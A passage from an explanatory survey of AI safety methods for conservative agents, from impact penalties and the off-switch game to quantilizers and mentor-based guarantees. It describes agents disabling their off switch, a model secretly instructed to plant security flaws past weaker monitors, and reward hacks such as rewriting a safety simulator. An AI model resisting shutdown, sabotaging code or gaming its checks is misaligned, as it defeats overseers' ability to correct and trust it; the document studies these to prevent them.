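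"Doing nothing" may also be dangerous. A car that does nothing on a winding road crashes, so an agent judged against that baseline isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. And in a world where small causes have large effects, every action is a huge deviation from the baseline. Stopping to help an old lady across the road changes which children people conceive, and an agent that could trace such effects would find its impact enormous whatever it did. If *β* were high, the agent would never move, and if it were low, the penalty would not prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions.

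### Measuring what is lost

The simplest measure of deviation gives a penalty of 1 if the agent can't get back to the baseline and 0 if it can, so the penalty is the same for a small irreversible loss as for a large one. An agent that has broken one vase can break another ninety-nine with no further penalty. In the box test, both routes make the exact starting position unreachable, since an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. Agents with this penalty therefore pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline was used.

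**Relative reachability**, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts how many other states the agent can no longer reach. In a world without chance, the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = *γ*^*n*,

where *n* is the number of steps on the quickest way from *x* to *y*, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. If there is no way from *x* to *y*, the reachability is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all *N* states:

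*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × the sum over all states *y* of max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

The "max" means that gains count as zero.

An invented world with five states shows how this works. A server holds two folders, one of old office photos and one of payroll files. The states are both folders on the server, only the photos left, only the payroll files left, both folders deleted, and both in an archive. In one step the agent can permanently delete either folder or both, move both to the archive, or bring both back from it. Both folders start on the server and nobody else touches them, so all three baselines are the same for the agent's first action.

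If the agent deletes the payroll files, it can reach only two of the five states it could reach before: "only the photos" and "neither". With *γ* = 1, losing the other three gives a penalty of 3/5 = 0.6. With *γ* = 0.9, the starting state had a reachability of 1 and each of the others 0.9, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/5 = 0.56.

| Action | Can it get back? (1 = no) | Relative reachability, *γ* = 1 | Relative reachability, *γ* = 0.9 |
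|---|---|---|---|
| Archive both folders | 0 | 0 | 0.074 |
| Delete the payroll files | 1 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Delete both folders | 1 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

The agent now receives a larger penalty for deleting both folders than for deleting one. In the box test, agents with this penalty took the longer route, because pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the right.

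### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues assumed that designers will make mistakes in the reward and correct them later. A correction comes too late if the agent has already broken equipment that the right goal requires. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the right goal, even before anyone has told it what that goal is. Keeping that ability has option value, which is also the reason for waiting before damming a valley.

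Their method, **attainable utility preservation**, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it keeps track of how well it could achieve each of them. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward it could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best for that goal. The penalty for action *a* is

the sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)| ÷ the sum over *i* of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing),

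where "nothing" is the action of doing nothing. The vertical bars mean that a gain counts the same as a loss. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus this penalty times a weight *λ*, which has the same role as *β*.

For the two folders, we can use three auxiliary goals: keeping the photos on the server, keeping the payroll files on the server, and keeping the server empty. Each gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the goal met, and each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Meeting a goal at every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and meeting it from the next step on is worth 9.

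| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Archive both | Delete payroll files | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the photos | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the payroll files | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the server empty | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| Penalty (total change ÷ 29) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Suppose the company's reward is 10 for deleting both folders, 8 for archiving them and 5 for deleting only the payroll files, and does not account for lost data. Without a penalty, the agent deletes both folders. Over a wide range of *λ*, from about 3.2 to about 77, it archives them instead, sparing files that nobody told it to spare. Above that range, it does nothing.

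This example uses hand-picked auxiliary goals, but Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in the box test. They reason that if the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, it would take an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the box. So these abilities are probably correlated, as they often are in everyday life, where a broken machine makes it harder to produce almost anything one might want to make.

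Penalizing gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals can discourage it from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch makes it better able to achieve almost any goal. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while an agent that was also penalized for gains, and that simulated delayed effects, left it alone. That agent passed all five of the study's tests, which also included a pacing human, a rescued vase and a passing pallet. But some of the penalty then falls on useful work. In the table, a third of the penalty for archiving comes from making it easier to keep the server empty, which is what the company asked for.

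### Rewarding the agent for what it could do next

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) replaced the penalty with a reward. They observed that side effects matter because people may later want something else from the same surroundings. If an agent breaks a vase, for example, no later task can involve putting flowers in it.

The agent therefore earns a bonus for being able to complete an unknown future task, which starts wherever the current one ends. In the simplest version, the future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be chosen. The bonus is the average reachability of all states, times a weight. In the world of the two folders, with *γ* = 0.9 and a weight of 1, the bonus is 0.92 at the start and 0.38 once the payroll files are gone.

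This bonus would again give the agent a reason to interfere. If a clerk is about to delete the payroll files because the company no longer needs them, the agent can keep its bonus at 0.92 by stopping her. To prevent this, the full method adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents head for the same target, and the real agent gets its reward only when the slower of the two arrives. In the second agent's world, the clerk has deleted the files, so it never reaches any state that includes them. The real agent's bonus is now 0.36 if it stops the clerk and 0.38 if it lets her go ahead.

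Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in any world without chance, this removes the incentive to interfere and the method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The two-folder world matches this result, since archiving leaves a bonus of 0.846, which is 0.92 minus the penalty of 0.074 in the earlier table.

In tests, an agent with no bonus caused an average of one side effect per episode in the vase and box worlds, two in a puzzle with two boxes and three in a puzzle with three. A bonus for being able to return to the start helped only with the vase. An agent that calculated the future-task bonus exactly caused no side effects in the first three worlds, but the calculation ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle, which has only a few dozen cells. An approximation by a small neural network handled that puzzle and cut the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04.

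### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a test suite, *SafeLife 1.0*, to find out whether such methods work in larger worlds. It is based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and a single disturbance can spread into chaos. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley called avoiding side effects "a large and unsolved problem".

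*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. These worlds have billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier tests, so the agent had to learn its estimates from experience. A neural network compressed what the agent saw into one number, and the only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning method without a penalty.

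| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced side effects even though it contains no information about green cells, and the agent earned less reward in only one of the four tasks. But the reductions varied widely, and the best result came from the only task on which the researchers tuned the method's settings. They scored the agents in the same worlds where they had trained them, but the penalty also reduced side effects in a separate experiment where every episode took place in a new world.

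A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, led to fewer side effects in two of the three tasks where little changes by itself, but agents trained with it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this penalty usually wandered and earned nothing. Some results remain unexplained. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, although more goals had helped in the small worlds. When the penalty was weighted too heavily, the agent stopped moving.

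SafeLife predates agents built from large language models. Tests in these games don't show how a penalty would work for an agent that can send e-mail or run commands on a company's servers.

### Other people's prospects and beliefs

The penalties so far measure what the agent itself can still do. If it archives the folders on the server, it receives almost no penalty because it can restore them. But if only the agent has the password to the archive, the payroll clerk has lost access to her files.

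*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2022) therefore adds to the agent's task reward a weighted term for how much reward the other agents in the same environment can expect in future. Depending on the weights, the agent's behaviour ranges from selfish to selfless. Suppose the clerk can expect 10 if she can get at the payroll files and 0 if she can't, and nobody wants the photos. With equal weights, locking away the payroll files reduces the agent's reward by 10, and deleting the photos doesn't reduce it. These figures are closer to what the company would want than any in the earlier tables, but they require an estimate of what other people are trying to do.

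An agent can also do harm without damaging any object, by changing what people believe. Klassen and colleagues (2023) call such changes "epistemic side effects" in a paper of that name, and describe a way to avoid some of them. If the agent moves the payroll files to an archive that the clerk can open, she can still use them. But she may think they are still on the server and start the payroll program as usual, or find them missing and spend the day typing them in again. A penalty that compares only the positions of files would miss both problems. The agent could prevent both with a one-line message, but none of the earlier penalties gives it a reason to send one.

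### A penalty that adjusts itself

With all these methods, developers have to find the weight by trial and error. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers picked the weight that gave the best result on the hidden score, which developers of a real agent don't have. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation so that the weight adjusts while the agent is working.

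They also replace the auxiliary goals with scores of any kind. Each score comes from an overseer, which could be a smaller language model that rates safety or a simple rule. In each situation the agent has several candidate actions, one of which is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. An action's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between the overseer's scores for that action and for the baseline. The agent estimates how useful each action is, subtracts *λ* times its penalty, and takes the action with the highest result.

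After each action, the system learns the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, or something in between. It then changes the weight by

*η* × (ℓ − *α*),

where *α* is the rate of violations that the developers are willing to accept and *η* is the size of the adjustments. With *α* = 5 per cent and *η* = 0.3, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 clean actions to cancel the effect of one violation, so the weight can stay level only if one action in 20 is a violation.

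Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first *T* actions is at most

*α* + (*λ*\*/*η* + 1)/*T*,

if the weight starts at 0 and *λ*\* is a weight so high that the agent always takes the baseline action. If *λ*\* is 0.9, the limit after 300 actions is 5 + 1.3 = 6.3 per cent. It holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an opponent picks them.

The proof assumes that a baseline action is always available and never counts as a violation, and that at least one overseer scores each other action differently from the baseline. It also assumes that the system learns the loss after every action. If the system can take up to 50 further actions before it learns a loss, the limit rises by 50/*T*, which after 300 actions is another 17 percentage points. If nobody noticed a missing payroll file for a year, the guarantee would be worthless for most of that year.

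In the main experiment, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch, which never had a deliberately hidden flaw, served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

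| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the violation rate close to its target, but the gain in solved problems was small. On the table's figures, picking the most thorough patch for a random 9 per cent of the problems and the least thorough for the rest would solve 13.5 per cent of the problems, only 0.8 percentage points fewer than with the ten overseers, and about 5 per cent of the patches would contain a planted flaw. The overseers evidently had trouble telling flawed patches from honest ones, and a guarantee on the violation rate doesn't change that. But the method can adapt, which a fixed random mixture can't.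 When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20 to 80 per cent midway, the violation rate stayed within about 2 points of the target.

The results were better in a text adventure game, where an unrestrained agent committed violations such as lying or stealing at a rate of 21.5 per cent. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent, and the agent's score was about the same.

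The adjustment rule also limits where the method is useful. Each action without a violation lowers the weight, so the agent gradually takes more risks until a violation occurs. That is acceptable if a violation means a rude reply, but not if it means wiping a hospital's records. Overman and Bayati write that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Can impact be measured without knowing what people value?

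Impact penalties were attractive because they seemed to offer a way to avoid harm without listing what counts as harm. Lindner and colleagues argue that they can't fully do this, since effects can be bad, neutral or good, and an agent can't tell which from the size of a change. An agent that moves about may alter the weather slightly, which nobody minds, or set off a hurricane. Amodei and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that side effects are only a stand-in for harm to other people's interests, and that an agent doesn't need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

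The two-folder world shows how the way states are described can introduce values unnoticed. Relative reachability gives the same penalty for deleting the photos as for deleting the payroll files, because each deletion rules out three states. If the designers also record the order of the photos, and there are ten possible orders, the number of states rises from five to 32. With *γ* = 1, the penalty is then 0.66 for deleting the payroll files and 0.94 for deleting the photos. Describing the photos in more detail gives them more weight than people's wages, though nobody decided that they were more important.

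Random auxiliary goals have the same difficulty, because they are also defined over whatever the designers chose to represent. Their success in the gridworlds is weaker evidence than it seems. Those worlds contain little besides a box or a vase, so almost any random goal depends on that object. In SafeLife, where there was more to represent, the same approach removed between a quarter and nearly three-quarters of the side effects.

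Designers need to know much less about human values to penalize side effects than to specify a complete goal. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large random change is more likely to do harm than good, just as a blind change to a working server is more likely to break it than improve it. An agent penalized for large changes will sometimes be too careful with things that don't matter, but it will also avoid damaging many things that nobody thought to mention. The argument is strongest for an office or a running computer system. It is weak where the present state is bad, because the penalty then discourages the agent from fixing it.

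Penalties can therefore still be used despite the objection, but they can't be free of values. Someone still has to decide which features of the world to represent, what counts as doing nothing and, in the 2026 method, what counts as a violation. These decisions are easier than listing every possible harm, and people can help with them. For example, Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which future tasks people are likely to want, so that the agent gets a larger penalty for losing the payroll files than for losing the photos.

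## Can uncertainty itself make an artificial agent careful?

An agent with an impact penalty still treats its task reward as correct and only subtracts the penalty from it. Another approach is to make the agent unsure what people want or how the world works, which gives it its own reason to be cautious. This approach responds to the general problem that an agent pursuing a proxy objective hard enough tends to damage whatever the objective leaves out.

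### Why proxies fail under pressure

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where people care about several things but the agent's objective contains only some of them. In one example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention and screen space are finite, the model limits the sum of their squares to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the objective.

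Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement, and 7 each for diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works well at first because the system gives up small amounts of things it has plenty of. After the middle stage, each gain in revenue and engagement does more harm than good, but the proxy keeps rising.

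Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this must happen under two conditions. First, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when each good thing brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one of the things the objective omits must be able to fall very low. The lower it can fall, the greater the eventual loss, without limit. The result holds whichever things the designer includes, as long as the objective is fixed and leaves something out.

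A proxy can also fail when it includes everything that matters. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes proxies that give the right things the wrong weights. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for something useful only as a means can ruin an objective. Suppose an agent earns 100 for each clean-up, which takes 50 steps, for an average of 2 per step. If the designers add 5 for every step on which the agent has administrator access, because access helps with clean-ups, the agent will earn the most by keeping its access and never cleaning anything.

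Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. First, if the agent could keep everything outside its objective exactly as it was, any gain on the proxy would be a real gain. Impact penalties aim for this ideal. Second, the designer can keep changing the objective. At the start of the example, more revenue and engagement would add the most value, so they belong in the proxy. Once all four numbers reach 5, no further trade helps, and the designer should switch the system off. This second remedy works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective.

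### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent for a fixed objective to be safe. In their model, the designer's true reward for each possible outcome lies between −1 and 1, and the designer gives the agent a proxy for it. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They call the objective "consequentialist" because it rewards outcomes, however the agent brings them about.

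One definition of catastrophe is based on a comparison of two kinds of ignorant agent. A robot with a random, untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal and probably destroys most of what people value. A catastrophe is any outcome worse than a chosen threshold between these two, so causing one takes competence.

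For example, an electricity company might reward a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing safety simulations. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent could relax the limits to reduce shutdowns and rewrite the simulator so that its code still passes, leaving the company at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid this trick once somebody had thought of it, but there are too many other tricks to list.

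According to the main theorem, an agent can avoid catastrophe only if its proxy contains at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/*a*) × *D*.

Here *a* is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. Each outcome's chance is averaged over the environments the agent might be in. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing a random goal.

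The first factor arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If only one outcome in a thousand is reachable, the agent must check about a thousand safe outcomes on average to find one it can bring about, and the designer has to supply enough information for all of them.

Whether the total is impractical depends on numbers nobody knows. If the threshold is 0.5 and the value of pursuing a random goal, with an allowance for how much it varies, is 0.01, then *D* is 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the designer needs 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind. They treat an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe, so specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such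 outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular than that, since anyone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. In a second theorem, the agent therefore generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely reduces the total, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. A group as broad as "the grid runs normally all year" contains so many outcomes that a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them, and 1/*a* would then be close to 1. The theorem is a strong argument against fixed objectives if human preferences are very irregular, but it doesn't show that they are.

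Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can be useful even if the designer tells it very little. They call this "Goldilocks' law" because the agent must be capable enough to help but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers already limit their systems this way when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. But this limits what the system can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues hope that agents can instead keep learning what people want while they work. They leave it to future research to find out when this would prevent a catastrophe.

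### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent can start learning what people want from its reward if it treats the reward as a clue rather than a definition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, but the robot later comes across lava. Because Alice's reward doesn't mention lava, a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava.

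In inverse reward design, the robot infers which true goals could have led Alice to write this reward. It assumes that she was likely to choose a reward that worked well in the places where she tested it. If Alice had wanted the robot to drive on grass, her reward would have worked badly in the tests, so the robot can be fairly sure that she didn't. But the tests contained no lava, so her reward would have worked equally well in them whether she hated lava, liked it or didn't care. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the reward.

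Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful, however. Suppose the route across the lava takes 8 steps and the way round takes 14, and each step has a value of −1. The robot thinks that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100 to Alice. These average to 0, so the expected value is −8 for crossing and −14 for going round, and a robot that maximises expected value will cross.

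Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine inverse reward design with planning that avoids risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, such as judging each route by the worst of the plausible rewards. The worst case is −108 for crossing and −14 for going round, so the robot goes round. In another test, one sensor identified a patch of ground as grass and another as the target. The robot avoided the patch and went to a target that both sensors recognised.

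The method suits the agent on the shared server. Suppose the developers tested it only on folders of temporary files and rewarded it for each gigabyte it freed. A reward that also deducted 1,000 for deleting payroll records would have led to the same behaviour in those tests, so the agent has to consider that the developers may have intended that penalty. A risk-averse agent will then leave the payroll records alone, but only if it recognises that the payroll folder is unlike the folders in the tests. It will also avoid new things that are harmless, such as a new kind of temporary file.

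### The off-switch game

An uncertain agent can also let somebody else decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing human control, such as disabling the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

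Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, it goes ahead only when the action is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the robot learns from the decision whether it should act, and loses nothing by waiting.

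Real people make mistakes. The last column of this table assumes that the human always stops bad actions but also wrongly stops 5 per cent of good ones:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for an imperfect human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.55 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.49 |

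When the robot is 99 per cent confident, it can gain at most 0.2 from the human's judgement but loses about 0.5 because of the human's mistakes, so it has a reason to disable the off switch. With these payoffs, a robot will wait for this human only if its confidence is below about 97.6 per cent.

Sometimes the robot is right not to wait for a human's decision. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car knows roughly what it should do and the child doesn't. Waiting also helps only if the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If people pressed the button at random, the robot would learn nothing from them, and waiting would only expose it to a random shutdown.

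*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when people are imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But as the table shows, a little uncertainty may not be enough.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a rough estimate of what each customer wants. The robot was most valuable when it was as uncertain as the quality of the estimates justified. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

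### What if the agent starts with the wrong beliefs?

The main objection to the scheme is that the agent's prior beliefs about people's goals may be wrong. The analysis of the off-switch game assumes that they are accurate. If the action is good only 60 per cent of the time but the robot is 99 per cent confident that it is good, the robot will act without waiting. Its average result will be −2, whereas waiting for the imperfect human would have given 5.7.

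More evidence may not help if the agent gives a probability of zero to the goal that people really have, because no evidence can raise that probability. The agent may instead become increasingly confident in whichever wrong goal best fits the evidence, and stop deferring to people. It is also likely to be overconfident about the plan it most wants to carry out, because of the optimizer's curse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, but they leave the effects of a wrong model to later work. Their model is also limited because the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it could learn in other ways, it might disable the off switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

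One reply is that the prior doesn't need to be accurate. In the example, the robot makes the right choice with any confidence below 97.6 per cent, even though the true figure is 60 per cent. Designers can so aim for a prior that is too wide and accept that the agent will sometimes wait unnecessarily. This protects against moderate overconfidence, but not against a prior that leaves out the true goal.

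Inverse reward design offers another reply to the objection, since it gives designers a principled way to choose what the agent should be uncertain about, which is anything their tests didn't cover. But it still needs a list of possible goals. The 2025 signalling paper leaves open whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that favour deferring. The objection is therefore serious, and the most direct way round it is a method that doesn't require beliefs about people's goals.

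### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016, an agent that starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a competent person might take, and a probability for each. It ranks the actions by its own estimate of their value, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability.

The agent keeps a fraction *q* of the total probability, so each action it keeps becomes 1/*q* times as likely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula that also covers ties. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times its ordinary level. This limit holds for any kind of harm, even if the agent does not know which actions are dangerous.

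Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary plans, all equally likely, with estimated values spread evenly from 0 to 100. One of them would be a disaster, and because of a flaw in the proxy it has the highest score:

| Fraction *q* | Average score | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (an ordinary choice) | 50 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 95 | 1% |
| 1% | 99.5 | 10% |
| 0.1% (only the top plan) | 100 | 100% |

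Choosing from the best tenth brings most of the benefit. Narrowing the choice from the best 10 per cent to the best 1 per cent adds only 4.5 points and makes the disaster ten times as likely. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one.

The limit is too weak to help when the harm is very severe or the agent acts very often. Suppose ordinary operators wipe a hospital's records once in every 100 million actions. With *q* at 0.1 per cent, the limit is once in 100,000 actions. An agent that acts 1,000 times a day could wipe the records about once every 100 days without exceeding the limit.

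The limit is also weak when ordinary behaviour rarely achieves the goal. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, *q* must be about one in a million for the agent to find it reliably, and the limit then allows a million times the ordinary harm. Long tasks cause a similar problem. An agent that picks each of 20 steps from the better half of the options can make a harmful sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Applying *q* once to whole plans avoids this multiplication, but this works only if some ordinary plans are good.

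Demski and Garrabrant also question where a trustworthy set of ordinary actions would come from. An administrator's recorded commands may do harm on a different server, even if they were harmless on the original ones. It is also unclear how to choose *q*. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open whether an agent could adjust a similar threshold as it learned.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how hard an agent optimises makes it worse at everything, including harmless work, and so is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning. It cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who combined this method with rewards for steps that an overseer approves of, and found that it kept language-model agents from learning tricks that take several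 steps. In one of their experiments, the agent wrote both a piece of software and the tests for it.

### Pessimism about how the world works

The agents in inverse reward design and the off-switch game are unsure about people's goals. An agent can also be cautious because it is unsure what its actions will do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It keeps the most likely models, just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed a threshold *β*. It then applies the maximin rule, choosing the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

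For example, suppose the agent on the server has three models and can either delete the old files or archive them:

| Model | Probability | Reward for deleting | Reward for archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the files | 90% | 1 | 0.8 |
| A payroll program needs them | 6% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| The server fails whatever the agent does | 4% | 0 | 0 |

If *β* is 85 per cent, the agent keeps only the first model and deletes the files. If *β* is 95 per cent, it keeps the first two. The worst case is then 0.1 for deleting and 0.7 for archiving, so it archives the files. If *β* is 98 per cent, it keeps all three, and the worst case is 0 for both actions.

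An agent that pessimistic would have no basis for choosing, and Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They therefore add a mentor, such as a human or a program known to be safe, who can choose an action for the agent. The agent always lets the mentor choose when its own worst case is 0. Otherwise, it is more likely to do so the more the mentor seems able to achieve.

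They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any event within a chosen limit of complexity, a high enough *β* makes it almost certain that the agent will never be the first to cause it. Designers don't have to know what the event is, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger, as long as the mentor would not cause the event.

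### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of the same if it carries on as before. A new scheme could gain it very little and might lose it a great deal, so it avoids new schemes for the same reason that employees with "golden handcuffs" stay in their jobs.

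Suppose *L* is 999 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.9. It sees a new scheme that could raise this to 1 but might instead reduce it to −999 forever. If the chance of that loss is *x*, the scheme's expected average reward is (1 − *x*) × 1 − 999*x* = 1 − 1000*x*. This is above 0.9 only if *x* is below 0.01 per cent.

A mentor takes over for the next step whenever the best value the agent can expect is −1 or lower. With *L* at 999, this happens once the chance of permanent disaster reaches 0.2 per cent, even if the agent otherwise expects the highest reward. The mentor can take any action, including shutting the agent down. Mentors also take over at random times, so that the agent can learn from them without doing its own risky experiments. These random takeovers become less frequent over time.

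Ebtekar and Cohen prove two properties:

- **Capability:** the agent learns to do at least as well as its best mentor almost all the time. Over *T* steps, the number at which it does noticeably worse grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 steps in the first million and a million in the first billion.
- **Safety:** if *L* is large enough, the agent never causes an event of a given complexity until a mentor has caused it. The complexity of an event is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can recognise it from the record of the agent's actions and observations.

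The agent treats new events as risky even when it doesn't know that they are bad. This is because, for any simple event, its prior includes worlds in which the first occurrence brings −*L* from then on. If nothing like the event has happened before, the agent has no evidence against those worlds.

The guarantees are far from practical use. The prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and no computer can calculate with it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, but they have not yet run any experiments.

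The *L* that the proof requires also doubles with each extra bit of complexity. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, *L* must be at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times an unknown constant. The proven limit on how often the mentor has to step in for safety is proportional to *L*, so at that level it is too large to be useful in practice. The actual number of interventions could be far lower, but nobody has shown that it is.

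The mentors would also be busy for a long time. In the proof's schedule, the chance of a random takeover at step *t* is *t*^(−1/3), and each takeover lasts ln *t* ÷ (6(1 − *γ*)) steps, where *γ* is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with one now. With *γ* at 0.99, a mentor would still be in charge about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion. A human couldn't do this job for an agent that takes thousands of steps a day.

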